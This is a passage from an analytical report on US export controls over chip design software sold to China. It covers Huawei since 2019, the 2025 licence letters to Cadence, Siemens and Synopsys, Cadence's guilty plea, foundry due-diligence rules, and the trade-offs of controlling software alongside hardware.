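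Under this combination, the Shenzhen firm can keep buying tools for its brake controller if the firm isn't listed, and its vendor must refuse to supply the accelerator team without a licence. This is close to what the US government wants, but the restriction works only if the vendor finds out about the accelerator, and a firm that expects a refusal has good reason not to mention it.

Tightening the technical entries would reduce that dependence, but BIS would need engineers' help to write them. Its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts, recommended the comment period on 3D006 in 2022. In the June 2026 briefing, SEMI described the government's engagement with these committees as limited, and proposals in Congress would restore their use. Without that advice, officials are more likely to fall back on lists of companies or a ban on a whole country, which require much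 less knowledge of the software.

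## How to tell whether a control works: Huawei since 2019 and the 2025 cut-off

An export control on design software requires vendors to stop supplying certain products or services. Customers feel the loss of some within hours and of others only after years, so the apparent effect of a control depends heavily on when someone checks. The best evidence comes from Huawei, which lost normal supply in 2019, and from China as a whole, which lost it for about six weeks in 2025.

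### What a vendor can withhold

| What the vendor stops | What still works | When the designer feels it |
|---|---|---|
| New licences | Existing copies | At once, for a new company or a growing team |
| Renewed licence keys | The program, until the old key expires | On the expiry date, and then completely |
| Updates and patches | The old version | At the next serious bug or the next new process |
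| Technical support | The software, without the vendor's help | At the next problem the engineers can't solve |
| New IP blocks | Blocks already downloaded | At the start of the next design |
| Tool files for a new foundry process | Files for older processes | When work on that process begins |

The key is the strongest of these levers because the program stops without it. Synopsys's contracts usually run for two to three and a half years, but the company issues a new key every year, according to TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China, but Key EDA Tools Remain* (2025), which cites the Chinese outlet Mydrivers. Mydrivers inferred that customers could keep using the software at least until their contracts ended. They may lose access sooner, because BIS treats renewing a key like exporting the software, even mid-contract. If renewal dates fall evenly over the year,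 about one customer in nine would lose its key within 40 days of a cut-off.

In the interview that IT之家 summarises, Ravi Subramanian of Synopsys said that the whole design of a chip now has to be finished in less than a year. A team that renewed its licence key just before a ban could therefore complete one chip, as long as it didn't need a fix from the vendor.

Designers at the newest nodes are the most likely to need such a fix because their foundry's rules are still changing. A ban on updates therefore hurts them first, even if it applies equally to everyone.

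### Huawei since 2019

From 16 May 2019, American companies needed a licence to send software or technology to Huawei, according to *License Required for Exports and Other Items Sent to Huawei and Affiliates* (2019), a client notice from the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Synopsys told its staff to stop sending Huawei updates and paused new IP sales, according to CDRinfo's *Huawei Loses Access to Chip Design Updates from Synopsys*, a summary of a Nikkei report. Huawei could still use its existing chip designs. Notebookcheck's *Huawei reportedly finishes work on Kirin 985 and 990* said that Huawei had finished designing its next phone processors but would find it exceptionally difficult to make successors from 2021 onwards.

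A year later, Huawei was still designing chips with American software. In May 2020, the Commerce Department complained in *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List* that Huawei used US software for its designs and then had foreign foundries make the chips with US equipment. The department's new rule covered designs that Huawei produced with certain American software and chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs on certain American machines. Foundries had 120 days to deliver chips already in production. In August, the department listed 38 more Huawei affiliates, according to Design & Reuse's *US Tightens Chip Export Screws on Huawei*.

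From May 2019 to September 2020, Huawei had lost its normal software supply but could still use TSMC. This is the only period in which an outsider can separate the effect of losing the software from the effect of losing TSMC. In October 2020, Huawei launched the Kirin 9000, a phone processor with over 15 billion transistors that TSMC made on its 5 nm process, then its newest. Losing software updates therefore didn't stop Huawei from finishing a leading chip. But a chip like that takes a couple of years to develop, so Huawei had probably done much of the work, and collected many of the files it needed, before the listing.

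After September 2020, the effects of the software and factory restrictions are hard to separate. Huawei launched no new flagship phone processor until August 2023, when the Kirin 9000S appeared, made by SMIC at 7 nm. This gap fits the 2019 forecast of trouble from 2021, but the factory restrictions could also explain it. Huawei had already designed a 5 nm chip, so the factories, not the software, must have forced the step back to 7 nm. The length of the gap is harder to explain. Huawei had to wait until SMIC could make 7 nm chips in volume, and its engineers had to produce a new layout for SMIC's process. Old or unfamiliar tools may have slowed the layout work, but if SMIC wasn't ready anyway, that would not have delayed the launch.

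Huawei has since released more Kirin processors and several Ascend chips for AI. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the research firm TechInsights took apart several Ascend 910Cs and concluded that TSMC had made the dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Because the layout of those dies had to follow TSMC's rules, the 910C provides little evidence of how well Huawei can design for a Chinese foundry with Chinese software. Nor does it prove that a Chinese company can now design and make an AI chip alone.

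It isn't clear which software Huawei uses. Stewart Randall, in TechNode (2025), says that Kirin and Ascend chips still rely on imported tools. Hawkins's *Chip design software makers win US reprieve in China trade deal* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk, a former China adviser at the State Department, as calling EDA sales "one of the few remaining inputs to Huawei’s chip development left untouched". That is hard to reconcile with Huawei's listing, which has required a licence for such sales since 2019, unless he meant sales to other companies that work with Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys Probed for Allegedly Supplying Chip Design Software to Chinese Companies* reports that the Commerce Department has looked into whether Synopsys software reached Huawei's chip unit, but this doesn't establish that it did.

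Huawei has probably been designing with both older American tools and newer Chinese ones, including those it says it validated for 14 nm in 2023. Its record since 2019 shows what a rich and skilled company can do when its supply is interrupted, but not what it could do with no American software at all.

A better test would compare a Huawei chip with one that another firm designed for the same SMIC process using current American tools. If Huawei's logic took up much more area or ran much slower, software would be a likely cause, although differences between the two firms' engineers could also explain the gap. The number of failed test chips and the months from RTL code to finished layout would also be useful, but Huawei has little reason to publish either.

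### The letters of May 2025

On 23 May 2025 BIS told Cadence and Siemens by letter that they now needed a licence to supply design software to China. According to Cadence's *Form 8-K* (2025), the requirement covered software under ECCN 3D991 and technology under 3E991 whenever a party to the deal was in China or was a Chinese military user anywhere. These codes cover ordinary design tools, so the letters affected the design of power regulators as well as AI chips. BIS had mostly used such letters to stop sales to particular companies. Applying one to every company in China was new, according to *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach*, an article by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis.

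Synopsys got its letter later. On its earnings call on Wednesday 28 May, an investor asked about rumours of a letter, and the company said it hadn't received one, according to Schnitger Corp's *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China*. The letter arrived on Thursday, and Synopsys withdrew the forecasts it had discussed the day before. Cadence kept its forecasts.

On Friday Synopsys told its staff in China to stop sales, deliveries and new orders. The internal letter, which Reuters reported in RTHK's *Chip design firm Synopsys forced to stop Chinese sales* (2025), said the measures also applied to foreign companies' employees at sites in China. Synopsys was acting on its "initial interpretation" of the rules and seems to have stopped everything before working out the details. By mid-June it was again selling some hardware and IP to existing customers, but not its main design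 tools.

| Vendor | Letter | What customers in China lost | After 2 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | 23 May | Downloads, by 29 May | Began restoring access |
| Siemens | 23 May | Access to items under both codes, including Calibre downloads by 29 May | Full access, sales and support back by 3 July |
| Synopsys | 29 May | Sales, new orders and the support website, with a partial restart in June | Began restoring access |

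The information on Cadence and Calibre downloads comes from one source at a Chinese chip designer, cited in Caixin's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025). *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025) similarly said that Siemens had restricted access to software and technology under both codes. BIS withdrew the letters on 2 July. Siemens confirmed the next day that its Chinese customers had full access again, according to Caixin's *U.S. Lifts Export Ban on Chip Design Software to China* (2025).

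The ban lasted 40 days for Cadence and Siemens and 34 for Synopsys. Software already installed in China kept running throughout. Kirkland & Ellis told clients that the letters barred updates, patches and other services but did not affect existing installations.

### How Chinese designers and toolmakers responded

Xiaomi had just launched the XRing 01, a phone processor for TSMC's 3 nm process, when the letters went out. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. ban on EDA software hits Chinese tech companies hard* names Xiaomi and Lenovo among the companies affected. Citing the Financial Times, it says they could probably keep using their existing software but would lose the updates and support they needed to keep designing chips for manufacture in Taiwan. A ban on updates would probably affect these customers first, and they are also the ones Chinese toolmakers can help least. Empyrean has few foundry certificates,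 and none of them cover timing or extraction.

Other designers had more time, but how much depended on when their contracts happened to end. Randall pointed out that companies whose contracts were about to end could face delays, while others could plan for alternatives. He thought the restrictions might help Chinese toolmakers but badly hurt Chinese chip designers.

Chinese toolmakers saw the ban as an opportunity. Yu Han, a senior market director at Empyrean, said at a conference in Nanjing that June that the company aimed to join the top tier of suppliers while the Americans struggled to sell in China. The ban could also bring Chinese toolmakers more of the bug reports they need, since customers with no alternative have to put up with unfinished tools.

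Empyrean's sales haven't obviously jumped, though. Its growth slowed in 2025 and recovered in 2026. The recovery might be a delayed effect of the ban, since a company that decided in June 2025 to leave Synopsys could still have had two or three years left on its contract, and few companies want to pay for two sets of tools. But much of the recent growth came from services, and customers may have had other reasons to buy. The six-week cut-off gave designers a good reason to look for other suppliers, but the revenue figures don't yet show how many did.

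Some responses to the ban wouldn't show up in any vendor's revenue. Schnitger Corp wondered at the time whether the ban would simply lead to more pirated software, and noted that some big Chinese electronics companies reportedly had their own tools in reserve.

The effect on finished chips is even harder to see. A 40-day delay is about a tenth of a one-year design schedule, and projects slip by that much for many ordinary reasons. Most license keys didn't expire in that time. A longer ban would have stopped more teams each month, and the damage would have grown faster once designers also hit bugs they couldn't get fixed, so nobody can estimate that damage by multiplying what happened in the first six weeks.

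### What the vendors' results show

When the letters arrived, China supplied about 16 percent of Synopsys's revenue and 12 percent of Cadence's, according to Hawkins. TrendForce puts Cadence's 2024 revenue from China at $550 million, down more than $100 million from 2023. The vendors' business in China was therefore already shrinking before the ban, so a lower share afterwards doesn't by itself measure the ban's effect.

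Synopsys's quarter from May to July contained the whole ban, so it is the best place to look for an effect. Before the letter, the company expected revenue of $1.755–1.785 billion, according to Investing.com's *Synopsys halts financial guidance amid new China export restrictions* (2025). In September, Synopsys (2025) reported $1.740 billion, which is $30 million below the middle of that range.

The true shortfall was probably larger, because the result included about two weeks of sales from Ansys, which Synopsys didn't own when it made the forecast. Ansys added about $0.8 billion in the fifteen weeks to the end of October. At an even rate, two weeks of sales would be about $105 million, and the shortfall in Synopsys's older business would be roughly $135 million. But Synopsys called Ansys's effect on the quarter immaterial, so both figures may be much lower.

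The ban covered 34 of the quarter's 92 days. If all revenue from China had stopped for those days, Synopsys would have lost about $80–105 million, depending on whether China's normal share was 12 or 16 percent. That is within the range of possible shortfalls, so the totals are consistent with almost any effect, from a complete loss of Chinese revenue during the ban to almost no loss.

The IP business is a cleaner measure because it includes nothing from Ansys. Its revenue fell by 8 percent from a year earlier, or roughly $40 million. On the earnings call, Synopsys (2025) gave three reasons for the unit's weak results: the restrictions had disrupted "design starts in China", a major foundry customer had problems, and some of its own product decisions hadn't worked out. Reuters reported that Synopsys shares fell by nearly 18.5 percent after the announcement.

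The remark about design starts is the most direct evidence that the ban affected chip projects. It makes sense that IP sales would fall first, because a customer usually licenses blocks when it begins a chip, while its tool licences cover several chips over several years. Some Chinese companies evidently put off new projects when they didn't know whether they would have working tools to finish them. Still, a company explaining a bad quarter has some reason to emphasise the government's decisions over other causes.

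But on the same call, Synopsys said its business in China had improved on the previous quarter, when there was no ban. Customers may have rushed to place orders in July after losing access once, or may have bought more in the first weeks of May. Either way, the ban did little immediate damage to total sales in China.

In August 2026 Synopsys (2026) forecast revenue of about $9.7 billion for the fiscal year, and it has since told investors to expect $11.15 billion in fiscal 2027. Much of that growth comes from Ansys and demand for AI chips, so these later results are limited evidence of how export controls affected the company. Like the September 2025 forecast, the August one assumed no further changes in export restrictions, so investors still bear the risk of such changes.

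### Software as a bargaining chip

Washington imposed the ban in response to Chinese limits on rare earths, metals used in products such as wind turbines and aircraft. Hawkins reports that under the deal the two governments finalised in late June, the United States promised to allow sales of design software, ethane and jet engines again, provided China first kept its promise to speed up rare earth exports. Ending the software ban was therefore worth something to Beijing, but how much is unclear because China got all three concessions together.

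Vendors had reason early on to suspect that the ban might not last. About two weeks after the letters, Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to President Trump, said that the United States might ease some chip controls in the talks, though not those on Nvidia's chips. Some officials were relieved to give up software because they considered Nvidia's chips more important. Fedasiuk disagreed and thought a lasting ban would have dealt a "decisive blow" to the schedule for Huawei's next chips. Huawei's experience after 2019 suggests that this was too confident, though a ban that also reached its suppliers and partners could have done more.

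China also had leverage over the vendors. While the ban was in force, China's competition regulator delayed Synopsys's $35 billion purchase of Ansys, according to a Financial Times report that TrendForce cites. Synopsys completed the purchase on 17 July, fifteen days after BIS withdrew the letters, which suggests but doesn't prove that the two events were connected.

On 10 October 2025, after China had widened its controls on rare earths, Trump threatened to restrict exports of "any and all critical software" from 1 November. He didn't define the term, which could have covered far more than chip design software. The two countries reached a truce before the deadline, and the restriction never took effect.

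Washington had used software as a threat twice in five months and given it up both times as part of a wider deal. This is decent evidence that Beijing takes the threat seriously. But Hawkins notes that China also achieved a long-standing goal by getting the United States to bargain over export controls, which it had previously refused to do. Repeated threats also give Chinese customers time to prepare. In its July filing, Cadence warned investors that some of these customers might already have found replacements for its tools.

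### The Cadence case

A control can also fail because the customer never loses the software. The main public example is a case against Cadence, which the Justice Department announced on 28 July 2025, less than four weeks after the ban ended. According to the department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, the company agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. It had supplied design hardware, software and IP without a licence to China's National University of Defense Technology. The United States had put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 over supercomputers that it believed had military and nuclear uses.

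The department counts at least 59 exports up to September 2020. Cadence then let a related chip company, Phytium, take over the contracts and supplied it until February 2021. Cadence's export control officer had emailed colleagues about the university's listing on the day it happened, so the company knew about it. Some employees of the Chinese subsidiary concealed the real customer from compliance staff, and staff involved in the sales earned commissions.

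The goods were worth $45.3 million, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025). Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), the maximum criminal fine is twice the gain, or $90.6 million, and a 20 percent reduction for cooperation and remedial work brings it to $72.5 million. Cadence also forfeits the $45.3 million and accepts three years of probation. BIS's civil penalty of $95 million overlaps with the criminal one, because each agency gives credit for part of what Cadence pays the other. The total is $140.6 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025).

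That is about a quarter of what Cadence earned in China in 2024, and 3.1 times the value of the illegal exports. If such sales were almost pure profit, a vendor that cared only about money would gain on average from making them as long as the chance of getting caught was below about 32 percent. Probation, legal costs and damage to the company's reputation strengthen the deterrent, but they fall on the company more than on a salesperson with a quota to meet.

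The case also took a long time, settling more than ten years after the university's listing and nearly five years after Cadence stopped selling to it. Cadence hadn't voluntarily reported the violations to the department. It received only partial credit for cooperating, partly because it hadn't arranged interviews with certain employees in China on its own initiative.

The delay is a serious problem for anyone measuring what a control achieves. Cadence was still supplying the university in 2019, but an analyst who looked at the university's work then would have assumed that it had managed for four years without new American tools. The same mistake is possible with any listed company that keeps producing good chips, including Huawei, and it makes the control look harmless when the vendor may not have applied it.

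## Whether to control software as well as hardware

A country needs both a design and a factory to make an advanced chip, so the scarcer of the two limits its output. If Chinese factories can't make 2 nm chips, taking away the software for designing them changes little for the moment. The United States already restricts chipmaking machines, finished AI chips and foundry services, so a control on design software is only worth what it adds to those restrictions.

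### How each shortage limits output

Engineers design a chip once, and a factory can make a million copies from the same file. A country's design ability therefore mostly limits which chips it can make, while its factories limit how many. A country needs only a few good AI accelerator designs, so if a software control leaves even one capable team with working tools, the country may still make as many chips as before.

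The chips may be worse, though. The computing power that a country gets from a year's production is roughly:

*C* = *W* × *n* × *s*

*W* is the number of wafers, *n* is the number of good chips on each, and *s* is the speed of each chip. Controls on machines limit *W*. Worse design software makes chips larger, which lowers *n*, or slower, which lowers *s*. If a chip is 10 percent larger and 20 percent slower, as in an earlier example, the same wafers give 0.8 / 1.1 = 0.73 times as much computing power, a loss of 27 percent. A country short of factories can't make up the loss with more wafers, so good design tools matter even when factories are the main limit.

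Delay has a similar effect. Suppose a new design would get 50 percent more computing power from each wafer, but losing a tool delays it by six months. The factory keeps making the old chip during that time, so the country loses as much computing power as three months of the old chip's production would have provided.

### If Chinese factories stay at about 7 nm

Kleinhans expected the ban on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to hold Chinese factories at around 7 nm for the foreseeable future. As long as they stay there, the control on GAAFET design software has no effect on chips made in China, because no Chinese factory could make a GAAFET chip.

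Controls on 7 nm design tools can have some effect, but it fades over time. 7 nm is a fixed standard, so Chinese toolmakers can catch up with it, and many designers already have American tools that work at 7 nm. Reinsch and Junusova report that Huawei bought a significant number of ten-year licences for tools that support designs down to 7 nm. If it bought them just before the United States listed it in May 2019, they last until 2029. But Fuller (2020), in *Cutting Off Our Nose to Spite Our Face*, cites an industry source who said that Huawei's contracts ran for one year, although two people in chip design said that the length varied by vendor. Huawei may have had both one-year and ten-year licences.

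In this case, a software control can impose roughly the 27 percent penalty on firms without good tools, for as long as Chinese tools remain poor at 7 nm. It may do much less to Huawei, the company Washington has tried hardest to slow down.

### If a Chinese designer can use a foreign foundry

Xiaomi designed its XRing 01 phone processor for TSMC's 3 nm process. For a company that can have its chips made at TSMC, the limits on Chinese factories don't matter, and design becomes the bottleneck. Chinese makers of design software can do little to help. The GAAFET control already has some effect, because a Chinese company's software vendor would need a licence if the company wanted to move from 3 nm to TSMC's 2 nm process.

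An AI accelerator made at 5 nm in Taiwan falls outside both the GAAFET control and the end-use rule, so a designer that isn't on the Entity List can freely buy the tools to design it.

Washington can still stop that accelerator at the foundry, so a software control would be a second barrier. The two barriers probably wouldn't be independent, because both depend on knowing who the customer really is. A shell company that fools TSMC can fool Synopsys in the same way. In July 2020, a representative of a small foreign toolmaker told Fuller that at least one listed company had already set up a shell company to obtain design software licences. If foundries caught 80 percent of forbidden designs and a software control independently stopped half of the rest, 10 percent would get through instead of 20. Because the barriers probably overlap, the actual share would probably be closer to 20 percent than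 to 10.

### If Chinese factories reach GAAFET production

Software controls would matter most if China got past the limits on its chip factories. A Chinese foundry with a new GAAFET process would need design software tuned to it, and Chinese software makers would be trying to tune theirs while the process was still changing.

The United States would need the control in place well before Chinese foundries begin producing GAAFET chips, because foundries start working with toolmakers about two years before production. A control that began when the first Chinese GAAFET chips appeared would come too late to slow their development.

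Having the control in place early also costs fairly little. Reinsch and Junusova say that the American vendors responded to the 2022 rule by customising their software to leave out GAAFET support, which lets them keep selling the rest. The control therefore works like insurance in case hardware controls fail. To use invented numbers, if China has a 30 percent chance of reaching GAAFET production within ten years, and the control would then delay useful chips by three years, the expected delay is about 0.9 years. The three-year delay would shrink over time, since a Chinese foundry with a GAAFET process could also give Chinese toolmakers the measurements they have lacked.

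### Checking designs at the factory instead

For chips that foreign foundries make, the United States can require the foundry to check what it is asked to produce, as an alternative to controlling the software.

It began doing this in January 2025, after chips made by TSMC had reached Huawei. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes this diversion as a back door through chip factories. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025), BIS was concerned that some designers had misrepresented their chips' performance and intended use. Companies had also asked for clearer instructions, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) was meant to give foundries "objective, bright-line rules".

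The rule works by presumption. If a foundry or packaging company wants to ship a logic chip made at about 16 nm or below, US law presumes that it is an advanced AI chip for data centres, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains. The shipper then needs an export licence unless it can overcome the presumption. The Korean trade newspaper ETNews, in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026), describes three ways to do that:

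- The US government has approved or authorised the chip's designer.
- The foundry itself verifies that the finished chip has fewer than a set number of transistors, normally 30 billion.
- A packaging company that the US government has approved verifies the same thing. There are 24 of these worldwide, six of them Korean.

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the second and third routes for many designers, leaving them only the first. The change applies to designers that are located in China, Russia or another country of concern, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one. It also applies to designers with the same ties to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. BIS says the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

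The change matters for chips below the transistor limit. If the imaginary Shenzhen firm's AI accelerator had 25 billion transistors, a foundry in Taiwan could previously have counted them and shipped the chip without a licence. Now the foundry needs a licence unless the US has approved or authorised the firm. As ETNews describes the rule, the same applies to a Chinese phone processor with 15 billion transistors, so the rule could affect many chips that have nothing to do with training AI.

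ETNews says the purpose is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and splitting AI chips into pieces that stay under the limit. AMD's MI455X has 320 billion transistors, so a chip of that size would need at least eleven such pieces. A foundry that sees only one piece can't easily tell what that piece will become part of.

Approval could become the bottleneck. In April, BIS (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for approved status to 31 December 2026. After that, applicants can count as authorised for only 180 days. If BIS takes longer to decide, a legitimate designer in Singapore could lose access to its foundry. Morrison Foerster notes that companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule, so parts of it may change.

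The November rule also seems to confirm that foundries must still check designers outside China. BIS left this unclear in May 2025, when it said it wouldn't enforce a separate rule on AI chip exports, and the chairman of the House Select Committee on China urged it to confirm the requirement. BIS has in effect done so by amending the foundry presumptions while formally cancelling the other rule.

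A foundry check has advantages over a software control. It catches an AI chip whether the designer used licensed, pirated, Chinese or open-source tools. It does not affect 28 nm designs and gives designers no new reason to abandon American software. It does give them a reason to move to Chinese foundries, though those have little advanced capacity.

The check's main weakness is that it can't control what Chinese foundries make. SMIC won't ask for American approval before it makes a Huawei chip. The check is therefore a good substitute for software controls only when the chip comes from TSMC or Samsung.

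### How software compares with hardware

| | Design software | EUV lithography machines | Finished AI chips | Foundry services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Roughly $2.5–7 billion for a full set, and years of tuning | ASML and 5,000 suppliers needed most of two decades | Needs both design tools and an advanced factory | $28 billion for one 2 nm factory, plus the knowledge to run it |
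| Ease of detection | Hard: files and keys can move online | Easy: few machines and few buyers | Fairly hard: small and easy to resell | Fairly easy: the foundry has the layout and ships the wafers |
| Need for continuing supply | High at new nodes, low at old ones | High: machines need servicing | Low for a chip already in use | High: every batch is a new order |
| Suppliers | Three for a full flow | One | A few leading designers | Three for the most advanced logic chips |

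Software is especially hard to police because it has so many buyers. Kleinhans points out that few companies can afford a chip factory, but a great many design chips. Reinsch and Junusova put the number of design companies in China at 3,243 in 2022. American officials can track a few dozen factories much more easily than thousands of design offices, some of which may be fronts.

Designers can also steal software by hacking its licence keys, which they cannot do with a lithography machine. Fuller describes this as the usual method and cites a case that Synopsys brought against a firm called InnoGrit. He argued that American vendors might sensibly ignore such theft by a company they could no longer sell to, because they would rather it used their tools for free than funded the development of a rival's. If he was right, vendors have much less incentive than governments to enforce a software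 ban.

The rules also treat online access to software and hardware differently. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS has historically not treated the use of software on an American server as an export, provided the user can't download it and receives no code, key or controlled technology. The rules used to have a similar gap for rented AI chips. Since November, exporters have needed a licence to supply a data centre if they know it will give companies headquartered in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of how much calculation chips can do. Nvidia's H200 falls in a class of chips with fewer than 21,000 units each, so the limit equals at least 570 such chips.

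Although software is a weaker chokepoint than hardware in some respects, it may be harder to replace than most chipmaking equipment. EUV machines are an unusually good chokepoint, but other equipment is easier to replace. People in the industry told Fuller that Japanese and other firms could make every type of American machine, given time. One private study estimated that a factory without American equipment would take four to six years to build, and Fuller thought heavy government support could bring that closer to two. He saw no comparable alternative to American design software anywhere. Fuller opposed controls on both, which makes his comparison somewhat more credible.

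American policy on finished chips also affects the value of a software control. In January, BIS (2026) said it would review sales of H200-class chips to China case by case, if exporters meet certain conditions, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. If China can buy those chips, stopping it from designing similar ones achieves little. A software control then matters mainly for chips better than those Washington lets China buy, or if Washington stops allowing those sales.

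### Who wants more control, and who wants less

Senator Cotton and Representative McCaul hold the broadest position in favour of controls. According to Kleinhans, people who take this view want the government to designate all design software as a "foundational technology", so that every sale to China needs a licence. The requirement would cover even tools for older nodes, where Chinese alternatives are strongest.

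Kleinhans favours a narrower control at the leading edge, where he thought Chinese toolmakers would depend on foreign foundries. He wrote that the GAAFET control would "most likely be enough" if the only aim were to slow China's chip designers. His wider strategy combines controls to "protect" a lead with efforts to "promote" innovation at home, and for this he cites a 2022 primer by Owen Daniels and Will Hunt at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

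Fuller, by contrast, recommended working with allies to control only chipmaking equipment. Under this approach, Chinese designers would keep their American software and could still order chips from TSMC and Samsung. He asked what could justify cutting off Alibaba, Baidu and others that often design chips for innocent commercial reasons. He also warned that customers and foundries outside China would start looking for other suppliers.

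Fuller, a critic of the controls, was right that Chinese tools were very unlikely to replace American ones within five years. If anything, he overestimated how much damage they would do. He thought Huawei's chip unit would not survive if the United States enforced the controls strictly and foundries didn't replace their American equipment, but Huawei has since released several new chips.

Fuller warned that foundries might bring in one or two new software partners as a precaution, but so far the same three vendors are still TSMC's main partners. The bigger problem with his proposal today is that it would let Chinese companies order advanced AI chips from TSMC. In 2020 that seemed a reasonable concession to keep Chinese business on good terms with the United States, but it conflicts directly with current American policy, which tries to keep such chips out of China.

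Cadence paid for a 2020 study by the consultancy Compass Lexecon on "stricter, unilateral" US controls. Unilateral controls raise a reasonable worry, because vendors in other countries can take the business. In this industry, however, foreign competition is limited. Reinsch and Junusova cite a 2023 report that Chinese customers use tools from 63 companies, including 37 Chinese and 14 American ones, but the German, French and Indian firms on the list mostly sell specialised tools. Even Kleinhans, who supports controls, uses the same Compass Lexecon study as a source for the American vendors' dominance in China and for Empyrean's target date for a full flow.

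Reinsch and Junusova, whose funders include the software vendors' association, reach a milder conclusion than their title suggests. They write in their summary that shortages of skilled workers and weak enforcement in chip design are more prevalent threats to American economic security than Chinese efforts to replace American products. This supports enforcing existing controls properly more than it supports dropping them.

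### Would lost sales damage American research?

Vendors pay for research out of their revenue, so a ban on sales to China could slow the development of American tools. The size of the effect depends on two numbers:

Research funded by China = sales in China × share of revenue spent on research

For Synopsys, that is 12 percent of sales times 35 percent, or about 4 percent of its revenue. When China's share was 16 percent, the figure was nearly 6 percent, so this argument has become weaker. The table shows the same calculation for all three vendors, using the latest figures available for each.

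| Vendor | Sales in China ($ billion) | Share spent on research | Research funded by China ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synopsys, fiscal 2025, without Ansys | 0.75 | 35% | 0.26 |
| Cadence, 2024 sales | 0.55 | 33% | 0.18 |
| Siemens EDA, assuming 12% of sales | 0.28 | 26% | 0.07 |
| Total | 1.58 | | 0.52 |

The three companies spend about $4.9 billion a year on research. If they lost all their Chinese sales and cut research in proportion, that spending would fall by about 11 percent.

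The real cut could be larger or smaller. An extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, so most of the lost revenue would come out of profit. To protect its profit entirely by cutting research, Synopsys would have to reduce research spending by $0.75 billion, or 30 percent. But it would then soon fall behind Cadence, so shareholders would probably bear much of the loss instead. At the growth rate Synopsys forecasts for fiscal 2027, it would replace $0.75 billion of lost sales in about six months, although it would still be smaller than if it had kept its sales in China.

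A total ban is also the worst case. If a narrower rule cost the vendors a quarter of their Chinese sales, a proportional cut to their research would be less than 3 percent. If the government thought that was too much, it could pay for the missing research for about $130 million a year. DARPA has already put hundreds of millions of dollars into open-source design tools, according to Kleinhans.

Lost sales are a weaker objection to software controls than to the hardware controls that the United States already has. In 2022, Kleinhans wrote that Cadence and Synopsys earned roughly 15 percent of their revenue in China, compared with more than 30 percent for some American equipment makers.

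### Would a ban help Chinese rivals more than it hurt American vendors?

Chinese customers would still spend some of the money they stopped sending to the United States. If a third of the $1.58 billion went to Chinese toolmakers, and they spent 35 percent of that on research, their research spending would grow by about $185 million a year. Reinsch and Junusova put all Chinese companies' research spending at $270 million, so it would rise by more than two-thirds, while American research spending would fall by about a tenth.

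That looks like a strong argument against a total ban, but China isn't especially short of money for these companies. A ban would help them more by giving them users who report bugs.

How many users Chinese toolmakers would gain depends on which tools the control covers. A ban that included 28 nm tools would send them thousands of customers whom they could already serve reasonably well. A ban on GAAFET tools sends them almost none, because they have no equivalent to offer and Chinese factories can't make the chips. For a ban on 7 nm tools, the number would be in between and would grow as Chinese tools improve, which would be worse for Washington.

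China would also keep building its own tools even if the United States lifted every control. Fuller traces China's support for its chip industry to the five-year plan that began in 1986, long before any American ban. The controls have given Chinese companies a better reason to use Chinese tools.

### Retaliation and bargaining

A software ban could provoke China into restricting something American companies need, such as rare earths. China can also delay the vendors' mergers, as it reportedly did with Synopsys and Ansys in 2025. Some of the harm would fall on industries that have nothing to do with chips.

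However, leaving software uncontrolled doesn't remove this risk. *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in November 2026 China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures over the American rule on rented computing power. That dispute was about chips, not design tools, so only the extra retaliation that a software control would cause should count against it. That extra retaliation is probably small for a narrow control that has existed since 2022, but a sudden ban on all design software could cause much more.

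Some people think software controls are useful because the government can lift them in exchange for concessions. Officials can stop new sales by letter and restart them within weeks, but they can't recall a lithography machine once a Chinese factory has it. The 2025 ban and its withdrawal showed that this approach can work.

But a government can't use the same control both as a permanent barrier and as something to give up in a deal. Each new threat gives Chinese companies more reason to pay for alternatives, so the next threat carries less leverage. Trading the control away also undermines the official reason for it, because it is hard to explain why a tool that was too dangerous for China to have becomes safe when rare earth shipments resume.

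These problems are worst for broad controls, which are also the most impressive threats. The GAAFET control has little bargaining value today because few Chinese companies need the software it restricts. That may also make the control easier for Washington to keep.

### Control the newest tools and open up the old ones

Kleinhans recommends pairing controls at the leading edge with public support for open-source design tools at older nodes. Controls depend on there being only a few suppliers, and open-source tools add to the number, but he argues that the two markets are different. A company designing a simple medical or industrial chip at 130 nm needs cheap tools that it can use without a large team of experts, while one designing an AI accelerator needs the best tools and a foundry's secret data.

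He compares this to operating systems, where Windows dominates desktop computers while Linux runs most internet servers. At home, more universities, startups and small manufacturers could afford to design chips, and the military could design specialised chips that would never sell in large numbers.

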